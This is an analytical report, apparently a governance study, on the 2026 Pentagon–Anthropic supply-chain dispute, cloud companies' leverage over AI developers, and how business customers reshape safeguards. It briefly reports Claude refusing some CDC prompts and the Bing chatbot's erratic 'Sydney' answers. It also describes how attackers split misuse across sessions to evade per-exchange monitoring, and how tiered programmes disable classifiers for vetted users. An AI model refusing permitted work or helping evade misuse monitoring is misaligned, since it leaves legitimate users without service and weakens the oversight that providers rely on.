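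Companies had to decide how to respond before they had those assurances. Lockheed Martin said in early March that it would follow the President's direction and look to other providers, although it expected little disruption. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. Hegseth never withdrew his ban, which stood for 27 days before Lin blocked it. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could have enforced the ban by quietly declining to sign new contracts with companies that ignored it. A government can gain leverage from such a threat even if it would lose in court, because a contractor may drop a supplier rather than wait for a ruling.

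Unlike the other measures, which penalized Anthropic for refusing, compulsory supply under the Defense Production Act would have taken away its ability to refuse. Hegseth did not invoke the act, so nobody tested whether it allows this.

### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Developers in India lost access overnight, as Constantin noted in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The models became available again on 1 July.

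No public evidence links this order to the contract dispute. It came nine days after Hegseth rejected Anthropic's request to reconsider the second designation, which might look suspicious, but it also came three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as one it had restricted because of its hacking ability. The government was also trying to control other developers' releases. It asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, and Lawfare describes the overall result as a licensing system in practice. Lin's finding of retaliation against Anthropic doesn't rely on the export controls.

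Concern about powerful new models therefore explains the order better than the dispute does. The dispute may still have affected how officials treated Anthropic, since OpenAI received a request and Anthropic an order, but the reason could also be that Anthropic's model was already on sale. Internal messages between the Commerce Department and the Pentagon would be much better evidence than the dates.

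### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for protected speech, denied it a fair procedure and misused section 3252. She did not question the Pentagon's right to buy from someone else.

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial motive for the government's actions. Lin relied heavily on what officials had written. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in a memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The punishment also came the day after Amodei's public refusal.

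The government then had to show that it would have done the same without the criticism. It argued that its risk assessment would have been the same if Anthropic had refused silently. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had accepted the two limits for years, granted Anthropic a top secret clearance and praised its work. She found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record from before the dispute became public. The government also said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of the contract. Lin thought this amounted to admitting that Anthropic would have been punished even if it had signed.

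That last inference is questionable. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the designation would follow if it refused his terms, which suggests that signing would have prevented the designation. Lin's argument is more convincing for the wider measures, because a disagreement over military contracts doesn't explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a defence contractor could not use it for civilian work.

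On procedure, Lin found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted, because it could have corrected a basic technical mistake. In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A replacement model has to pass the Pentagon's own tests before the Pentagon deploys it. Michael repeated his warning in a sworn statement on 17 March, but in another a week later he discussed only the risk from updates.

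The government also cited a problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, where Claude had refused some prompts in 2025. In this case, a supplier's safeguards did interfere with government work. But the agency was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Lin saw no sign that anyone had caused it deliberately.

Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system, add harmful functions to it or otherwise undermine it. Lin concluded that Congress was concerned with covert acts. A company that openly refuses a contract term is not sabotaging anything.

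Hegseth had also skipped steps that the law requires. He stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while still negotiating with Anthropic, and finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

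Anthropic lost one substantial argument, that the President exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using Claude. Lin found that Anthropic had not shown this, but she still blocked agencies from carrying out the order because it was retaliatory and Anthropic had not been given a fair procedure.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas that Judge Neomi Rao joined. The decision depended largely on a difference between the two statutes. As Bot Mutiny explains, the majority held that the 2018 law applies to anyone who might "manipulate" how a product is built or works and so stop it from functioning, even if that person is neither an adversary nor acting out of malice.

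The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic said that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. On this reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain military tasks could be manipulating it even if the developer announces the refusals in advance.

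This addresses a weakness in Lin's technical argument. She was right that Anthropic couldn't interfere with a model already in use, and that the Pentagon could test a new one before accepting it. But if the new version refused a task, the Pentagon would have to choose between an older model and one it couldn't fully use. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a pro-administration think tank, made a similar argument in the only outside brief filed for the government, writing that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter a critical technology is an operational risk even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage.

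The majority also rejected Anthropic's other complaints:

- **Narrower measures.** Hegseth could make a "clean break" rather than examine every use of Claude by every major contractor.
- **Advance notice.** Any failure to give it was harmless. The Pentagon sent its supporting material on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth rejected its arguments on 3 June.
- **Free speech.** Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected, but the Pentagon excluded the company because it refused "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not because it supported regulation.

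Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, including "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and that together they describe deliberate and deceptive acts. In her view, the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the defence secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

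The two courts can both be right about the statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. Their free speech rulings are harder to reconcile, although Lin considered the President's order and the business ban together with the first designation, while the D.C. Circuit considered only the second. Anthropic's refusal may well be enough to explain why the Pentagon excluded Claude from its own supply chain, but it is a much weaker explanation for the attempt to cut off Anthropic's civilian business.

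The ruling could affect other AI developers, since they all shape their models through training. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that the ruling widens the range of conduct that counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier objected that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points, while the record of Congress's debates suggests that lawmakers had different threats in mind.

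On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The second designation stays in force in the meantime.

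### The losses Anthropic claimed

Anthropic told Lin that if all the measures stood, it would lose between 50% and 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the Pentagon. It estimated that its total revenue in 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a loss of $2 billion would be 20 times the most the Pentagon's contract could have paid in a year.

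Anthropic's estimate of billions in losses was a forecast by a company asking for protection, so it had good reason to present the damage as severe. The government offered no competing estimate. Some press reports describe the billions as already lost, including a Reuters report in Defense News that Anthropic says the designation "has cost it billions". The figure in Lin's ruling is what Anthropic would lose if the measures took full effect, and her injunction stopped most of them within a month.

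The evidence of actual losses is more modest. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic several million dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. This was a knock-on loss, since the agency is not part of the Pentagon. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Trade associations told Lin that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, but didn't give a total for the damage.

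Anthropic still grew quickly. Some consumers signed up in March 2026 out of sympathy. The company's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of that year, and on 19 November it sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest stock market debut on record (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026).

The government used reports of this growth to argue that Anthropic had suffered no real harm. Lin gave the reports little weight because they covered a period when her injunction was in force. The injunction blocked the business ban less than a week before the second quarter began, so the growth can't show what the ban would have done. The growth is better evidence of the effect of the second designation, which was in force throughout. Losing the Pentagon and contractors' defence work did not stop Anthropic's growth, though it may have slowed it.

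### What each side got

Anthropic kept both limits through the ultimatum, the designations and months of litigation. But a usage policy covers only use of the developer's own product, so Anthropic's limits no longer applied to the work the Pentagon moved to other models.

The Pentagon largely got what it wanted from other suppliers. Seven other companies had signed by May, although their terms vary and OpenAI says its agreement rules out the same two uses. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, its gain was the right to make that decision itself.

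Removing Claude took the Pentagon longer than the 180 days it had allowed, which ended around 1 September. Constantin reported that Michael said that month that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, and that he expected to finish by the end of September. Claude was therefore hard to replace quickly, which probably gave Anthropic some leverage in February, but not enough to change the Pentagon's mind, because Hegseth had other suppliers ready and Anthropic had agreed to keep the service running during the transition.

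Other parts of the government kept dealing with Anthropic. In April Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, a new model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos while the rest of the department was removing Claude. In October the General Services Administration expanded its own agreement with the company. Hegseth's threat to cut Anthropic off from the whole government was hard to sustain because the company had something these agencies wanted and could not easily get elsewhere.

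## What cloud companies can demand as sellers, hosts and investors

Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic could have done the most damage through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also serve the Pentagon. They sell Claude on their cloud marketplaces, supply much of Anthropic's computing capacity, own shares in the company and develop competing models. Microsoft has had the same four relationships with OpenAI.

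A cloud company can be an AI developer's seller, host and investor, and each role gives it something to withhold. Anthropic warned investors in a draft prospectus that these overlapping roles create incentives that "may not be fully aligned" with its own interests, according to *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report carried by KSL.

| Role | What the cloud company could withhold | What weakens the threat |
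| --- | --- | --- |
| Reseller | Its listing of the model, help from its sales staff, and money it has collected from customers | It would lose its fees, and many customers could buy directly |
| Computing supplier | New capacity, prompt delivery, a good price at renewal | It would put a very large account at risk |
| Investor | Further financing | Its existing shares would lose value if the developer suffered |
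| Competitor | Equal treatment alongside its own models | Its customers want a choice of models |

*Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded a $16.8 billion gain on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. A public ultimatum like Hegseth's would put such gains at risk, so a cloud company that disliked one of Anthropic's rules would probably ask privately for a change, and outsiders might never hear of it.

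That restraint could weaken as the cloud companies' own models improve. In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, ordered Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to answer questions about their partnerships. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) quotes one cloud company that saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. Once it has such a model, it would lose less if the partnership ended. At least one cloud company could also see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, which would help it estimate how far the developer was financially able to refuse its demands.

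### What the computing contracts commit

Anthropic has committed to pay the three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. That is about 31% of its total commitments for computing and infrastructure (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Anthropic also rents capacity on much looser terms from SpaceXAI, the part of Elon Musk's SpaceX that develops the Grok models. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes when Anthropic can leave each contract.

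| Supplier | Commitment | Period | Per year | When Anthropic can leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | If Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | If Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | If Microsoft does the same; also for any capacity it has not delivered |
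| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | $37.2 billion at full delivery | On 90 days' notice, after fixed periods ending in January and March 2027 |

The yearly figures for the three cloud companies spread each minimum evenly over the contract, so actual payments may differ. The minimums have grown quickly. Microsoft's minimum was $31.4 billion in the draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September 2026.

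A developer in a dispute with its host could normally threaten to move its business elsewhere. Under these contracts, Anthropic would have to pay the minimums even if it moved, so it can threaten only to send future growth to another company.

The contracts also protect Anthropic, because a host that failed to deliver could lose its payments. That protection may not help much in a shortage, though. If Microsoft delivers late, Anthropic can cancel the missing capacity and save the money, but it still has to find the computers. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the capacity it rents from others was running late. Nothing suggests that the delays were related to Anthropic's rules, but a host that wanted to apply pressure could delay deliveries and give the same explanation.

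It is less clear when the hosts can suspend service, for example whether they can do so if one of Anthropic's customers breaks a host's own rules. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists financing agreements and a chip lease among the 33 exhibits Anthropic published with its prospectus, but no hosting or marketplace contracts.

SpaceXAI can also cancel on 90 days' notice, which gives it unusually strong leverage. At full delivery, Anthropic would pay it more per year than the average annual minimums for the three cloud companies combined. Musk's company competes with Anthropic and also supplies models to the Pentagon, so it could benefit in two ways from Anthropic's difficulties. It has not publicly threatened to cancel unless Anthropic changes its policies, and it would lose about $3.1 billion a month by cancelling. Still, a director assessing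 which supplier could do the most harm at short notice should consider SpaceXAI before Amazon.

Fixed computing bills also make it more expensive to refuse other customers. Across all its commitments, Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. Kahn reported that the company told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." If a large customer left over a usage rule, Anthropic would lose that revenue but still owe the same amount. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could absorb such a loss for some time.

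### Investors without votes

The cloud companies have little formal power as shareholders. Anthropic issues a class of stock, held mainly by "strategic business partners", that carries a vote only where the law requires one. Its agreements also limit Amazon to 12% of the company and Google to 14.99%, although each can waive its own limit.

Cloud companies have more influence over future financing. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion by the end of 2030 if Anthropic meets revenue targets and certain conditions in its computing agreements with other companies. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets and capacity figures in the published contracts.

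A revenue target could discourage Anthropic from enforcing its rules even if Google never mentioned them. If Anthropic were just above the target and refused a large customer, it could lose that customer's payments and drop below the target, which would let Google delay its financing. But Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the targets, and the $35 billion from both companies is small compared with Anthropic's cash and the roughly $81 billion it raised in November. The same financing would give the investors much more leverage over a developer that was short of money.

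Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older loans to Anthropic. When they fall due, Amazon can recover the debt by keeping money it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. This could strain Anthropic's cash flow in a dispute, but Amazon can keep no more than the amount of the loans.

The FTC's staff found that at least one cloud company had a right to be consulted by its partner, and that at least one received advance notice of important decisions. The companies used these rights to varying degrees. The staff did not list control over a developer's usage policy among the partnerships' key terms, although the published version is heavily redacted and such a term could be among the redactions.

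Anthropic's dependence on the three cloud companies is therefore well documented, but no public evidence yet shows that any of them has used it to change Anthropic's usage policy. The evidence of dependence comes mostly from Anthropic. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' own filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which both sides named. Those four did not include Google's or Microsoft's, so someone who read only those two companies' filings could miss much of the connection.

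### Whose rules apply in a marketplace

A customer who buys Claude through one of the three marketplaces has a contract with Anthropic, and Anthropic pays the cloud company a fee. The customer has to follow both Anthropic's usage policy and the cloud company's terms for its own service. Where they differ, the stricter rule applies, because permission from one company doesn't bind the other. An agency with an exception from Anthropic could still break Amazon's terms. Cloud companies sometimes enforce their own rules against military customers, as Microsoft did when it restricted an Israeli military unit's use of its services.

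Microsoft has sold OpenAI's models differently, as part of its own service and under its own terms. It told customers that they would be "running the same models as OpenAI", with content filtering included. *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft was still selling OpenAI's most capable model in September 2026.

| | Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Claude on Google Cloud | OpenAI's models on Microsoft's service |
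| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who contracts with the customer for the model | Anthropic | Anthropic | Microsoft |
| Main usage rules | Anthropic's, plus Amazon's | Anthropic's, plus Google's | Microsoft's |
| Who is best placed to spot misuse | Amazon, as host | Google, as host | Microsoft, as host |

Monitoring matters as much as the written rules. In 2025 Amazon told Bedrock customers in its documentation that developers could not see their prompts or the models' answers, and Microsoft gave its customers the same assurance about OpenAI. Both cloud companies ran their own checks for abuse. This protects customers' secrets, but it means that Anthropic can have a rule that only Amazon can enforce. If a data broker used Claude on Bedrock to work out where particular people live, which Anthropic's policy forbids, Anthropic might learn of it only if Amazon noticed and told it.

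Anyone checking a marketplace purchase should therefore find out which policies the contract names, who can read the prompts, who controls the filters and who can suspend the account.

A marketplace agreement can also affect how a developer releases a model. FTC staff found at least one partnership in which the developer could not release a new model on its own service before putting it on its partner's cloud. Such a term would stop a developer from trying out a risky model first on its own service, where its staff could watch for misuse. One cloud company also sought equal "terms of service". If it got them, a developer that relaxed a rule for its direct customers might have to relax it for the cloud company's customers too.

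### The Pentagon's route through Microsoft

Wired reported that the Pentagon tested OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure in 2023, while OpenAI still banned military use. Microsoft has confirmed only part of the report. It did not say when the Pentagon gained access, as Gizmodo noted, and it said the service was not approved for top secret work until 2025. The claim that the Pentagon used the service before January 2024 therefore depends on Wired's unnamed sources.

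Even if those sources are right, they don't show that Microsoft asked OpenAI to drop its ban. Microsoft had little need to ask, because it could sell the models under its own rules. People sometimes confuse the 2023 tests with a later deal, made after OpenAI had removed its ban. In August 2024 Microsoft and Palantir partnered to offer AI services, including GPT-4, to defence and intelligence agencies in classified settings, according to Fortune (2024).

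### GPT-4 in India

The best-documented case of a cloud company overriding a safety process also involves Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2021 the companies began jointly reviewing powerful models through the Deployment Safety Board. According to a 2023 Microsoft policy document, they agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in a product. Microsoft said they had used this process for GPT-4.

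Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the joint board's clearance, according to an investigation The New Yorker published in April 2026. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the investigation, which drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Microsoft first denied using OpenAI's models in the Indian tests, but told The New York Times in 2024 that some of the tests had included an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

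OpenAI also urged caution before Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot to a wider audience in February 2023. It warned that the model's inaccurate and strange answers might take time to reduce, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*. Microsoft went ahead, and the chatbot soon told a New York Times columnist that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him, as Fortune (2023) recounted. Microsoft then limited the chatbot's responses. Users in India appear to have used the chatbot months earlier, and Semafor criticised Microsoft for not disclosing at first that it had tested the chatbot there, or what it might have learned.

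Microsoft didn't need leverage in either case because it already had the model and could release it in its own product whatever OpenAI advised. A developer's safety framework offers little protection against a partner that holds a copy of the model, unless the contract forbids release without approval and the developer can enforce that term. A joint board would have had more power if OpenAI had handed over each model only after the board approved it.

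Pressure to skip a review can come from inside a developer. In a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass a safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) calls the board "internal" and doesn't connect it with Microsoft, so the episode is poor evidence of a cloud company's influence.

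### How the Microsoft–OpenAI agreement changed

Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and the companies reaffirmed the arrangement in January 2023. Microsoft had extensive rights to OpenAI's technology. When OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". OpenAI would probably not have won a dispute by threatening to withdraw its models, because Microsoft could have kept developing them.

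OpenAI has gained more freedom since then:

- **July 2024.** Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board, which had let it attend meetings without a vote. It was still to receive information from OpenAI, and the companies planned regular meetings on subjects that included safety.
- **January 2025.** OpenAI could use other companies' computing capacity, although Microsoft kept the right to match their offers for new capacity.
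- **October 2025.** Microsoft gave up that right. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Microsoft also held about 27% of OpenAI after the company reorganised.

The October agreement also let OpenAI offer its models to US national security customers on any company's cloud. This made it easier for OpenAI to deal with the Pentagon directly and set its own terms, as it did for classified networks in February 2026. If a developer can reach an agency only through a cloud company, the cloud company can set terms that determine what the agency may do. In a direct sale, the developer can insist on its own limits and filters, but the agency can also press it to remove them.

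OpenAI still depended on Microsoft after the changes. It owed Microsoft very large payments for computing, and Microsoft still had access to its technology. But Microsoft had less leverage as a host once OpenAI could buy capacity elsewhere. FTC staff had warned that exclusive terms and technical barriers could make it hard for developers to switch cloud companies, and ending exclusivity removed one of those obstacles.

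### What the cloud companies did after Anthropic's designation

On 5 March 2026, six days after Hegseth announced his ban, Microsoft became the first major company to say it would keep offering Anthropic's products. It also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Microsoft sells to the Pentagon, so this carried some risk while the ban was in force.

All three cloud companies were still selling Claude when Anthropic filed its prospectus in October. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through their marketplaces, so it could have lost far more than its defence contract was worth if one of them had dropped Claude to please the Pentagon.

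Google and Amazon also put more money into Anthropic. In March, the month of the designation, Google agreed to buy about $10 billion of its shares, and in April Amazon agreed to buy about $5 billion. Amazon signed after Judge Lin had blocked Hegseth's ban, so it faced less danger than Microsoft had. The deals were also commercially attractive, since both companies were signing Anthropic up to spend more than $100 billion on their computing services, so they don't show that either company supported Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons.

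Google's conduct shows that these roles can conflict. By investing in Anthropic and selling Claude to civilian customers, Google helped Anthropic withstand the consequences of refusing. But it also competed with Anthropic by agreeing to supply the Pentagon with its own models, on terms that reportedly gave Google no veto over lawful uses, and this made Anthropic easier to replace.

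## When business customers and consumers loosen or tighten the rules

Microsoft hosts and sells Claude, but it is also a business customer whose employees use the model. In June 2026, within a day of the release of Claude Fable 5, Microsoft restricted its employees' use of that version because Anthropic had begun keeping customers' data for 30 days, according to a Verge report cited by Reuters. Less than three months later, Anthropic changed the data-retention rule.

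Most businesses have no interest in weapons or mass surveillance, and they rarely ask a developer to lift a ban. They ask for changes to filters, data storage and access, and some of these changes make misuse easier.

| What businesses ask for | Effect on misuse prevention |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer refusals | None if the filter becomes more accurate; weaker if it only becomes more lenient |
| No retention of their data | Weaker, unless the developer has another way to spot misuse spread over many sessions |
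| Access to restricted capabilities | Weaker if vetting fails; stronger if defenders fix flaws before attackers find them |
| Stronger security and audits | Stronger, especially against thieves using stolen accounts |
| Predictable behaviour and notice of changes | Mixed: fewer surprises, but the developer may be slower to tighten a safeguard |

### Fewer refusals

Fable 5 came with classifiers that redirect certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said at the launch that it had deliberately made the classifiers cautious and that they would catch some harmless requests. They redirected requests in fewer than 5% of sessions, but they redirected most requests about biology and chemistry.

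Joseph Perla, who runs a company that routes requests between models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it promised 85% fewer interventions on biology and medical questions, and about 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users. Customers may have sped up the change, but Anthropic had already said in June that it meant to narrow the filters.

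A fall in interventions doesn't show whether a filter has become weaker. Suppose 100 of a million sessions are attacks, and a filter stops 95 of them along with 40,000 harmless sessions. Cutting interventions by 85% would leave about 6,000. A more accurate filter could still stop the same 95 attacks, while one that just requires stronger evidence might stop only 60. To tell which change had been made, an outsider would need to know what share of real attacks got through before and after it.

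### No retention of data

Many businesses had agreements for zero data retention, under which the developer deletes prompts and answers once it has processed them. Anthropic stopped offering this for Fable 5 and similarly capable models, including through cloud marketplaces. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company did this because an attacker can split a job across many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and then discards it will miss the pattern. Stolen customer logins are also hard to detect without a record of normal use.

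The customers had good reasons to object. Banks, hospitals and law firms have legal duties about who may see their records, and letting another company hold client data can mean notifying every client and rewriting contracts. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* also raised the possibility of governments gaining access to what Anthropic stored.

On 19 August OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system that looks for patterns across sessions while the data stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under keys that only the customer holds. Thirteen days later Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention until the new system was ready.

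This is the clearest public case of business customers changing a developer's safeguard. Anthropic attributes the new design to their feedback. It says it consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important, so the consultation probably began well before OpenAI's announcement. Competition may still have affected the timing and the interim offer. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described the change as a reversal after pushback from enterprises.

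The two systems differ in who receives a warning. Anthropic's sends it to the customer, whose staff investigate, and no Anthropic employee has to review it. That works well if a thief has stolen the bank's login, but less well if the bank's own staff are misusing the model. OpenAI's system sends OpenAI the type and severity of the suspected misuse, but not the content, so OpenAI can act even if the customer does nothing.

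The interim arrangement is weaker than either. An eligible customer can use Fable for internal work with no stored record, which removes the protection that Anthropic called necessary in June. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the usage policy and real-time classifiers still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement if someone abuses it. Anthropic had still not made the permanent system generally available when it released Fable 5.2 in November.

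### Tiered access

A developer can also give vetted customers capabilities it withholds from everyone else. Anthropic first did this on a large scale in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, which it gave to 11 named partners and more than 40 other organisations, as Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains. Others spent the next two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and by early June Anthropic had granted it to more than 200 companies and governments.

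The public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 users simply have some of the classifiers switched off. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

| Level | Who qualifies | What they can do | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense | Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, individual researchers | Analyse malware, respond to attacks, confirm flaws | Anthropic verifies identity and reviews the stated work |
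| Red Team | Testing firms and in-house teams that attack systems with permission; up to 75 users | Develop attack tools and exploits | Anthropic also reviews evidence such as certifications or past test reports |
| Specialized | Teams testing systems such as power grids or interbank transfers; up to 25 users | Research the most severe techniques | Anthropic, together with the US government |

The usage policy applies at every level, and Anthropic forbids some acts outright, such as extortion and mass destruction of data. Applicants attest to their own security controls. These requirements can improve a customer's defences. From 15 December, even the lowest level will require phishing-resistant logins and no longer allow long-lived access keys.

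Early partners in Project Glasswing, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, move to the highest level without new approval for current models. The programme normally requires data retention, but a customer with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme for internal work without retention. Such a customer has fewer filters and no stored record, so Anthropic has given up two safeguards that could otherwise have compensated for each other.

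In October Anthropic said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass the capabilities on or use them for other purposes. It also considers the risk that someone could compel an organisation to share its access. A government connection makes these exceptions harder to get, even though it makes exceptions to the usage policy possible.

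OpenAI's comparable programme began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber and now has two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue gives defenders OpenAI's general models with adjusted safeguards, while Red gives them models trained specifically for security work, as OpenAI describes them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports how often each one answered requests for advanced security work, such as chaining exploits together:

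| Model | Requests answered |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model | 1.5% |
| The same model through Daybreak Blue | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, through Daybreak Red | 95% |

According to Axios, Blue removes the cybersecurity guardrails around the model. If so, the remaining refusals must come mostly from the model's training, and OpenAI had to train another model to get past them. Anthropic can grant similar access by changing a setting. Because this takes less work, Anthropic may find it harder to refuse a valuable customer, but it can also satisfy that customer without loosening the filters for everyone.

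OpenAI decides who joins its programme. Applicants must describe their work and pass an identity check, and OpenAI can suspend them at its sole discretion. The terms for government users allow only defensive work. A military hacking unit could act lawfully and still break that rule, so these terms are much stricter than an "any lawful use" term. OpenAI has also warned that it may limit its more permissive models for customers with zero data retention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

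Both developers profit from these programmes because vetted customers pay for what others can't buy. A board member could ask how many applications the company has turned down and whether any came from its largest customers.

### What enforcement costs

Some customers break the rules and hope that nobody stops them. Customers that Anthropic identified as violating its usage policy or commercial terms produced 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, or about as much as each of Anthropic's five largest customers paid on average. The Pentagon's contract could have brought in at most $75 million over the same period.

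Only some of this revenue probably came from dangerous uses. The estimate covers breaches of commercial terms as well as the usage policy, and Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of the revenue to distillation, in which a customer queries a model a huge number of times to train another one. The estimate also appears to count everything these customers paid, including for permitted work, but it leaves out anyone Anthropic failed to catch.

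If Anthropic had cut off all these customers and replaced none, it would have lost roughly $1.4 billion to $2 billion in profit before selling costs, at the margin it earned in the first half of the year. The actual loss would be lower, because Anthropic could resell scarce computing capacity and may need to suspend only some accounts. Anthropic told investors that stricter enforcement could reduce its revenue and growth, but did not say when or by how much.

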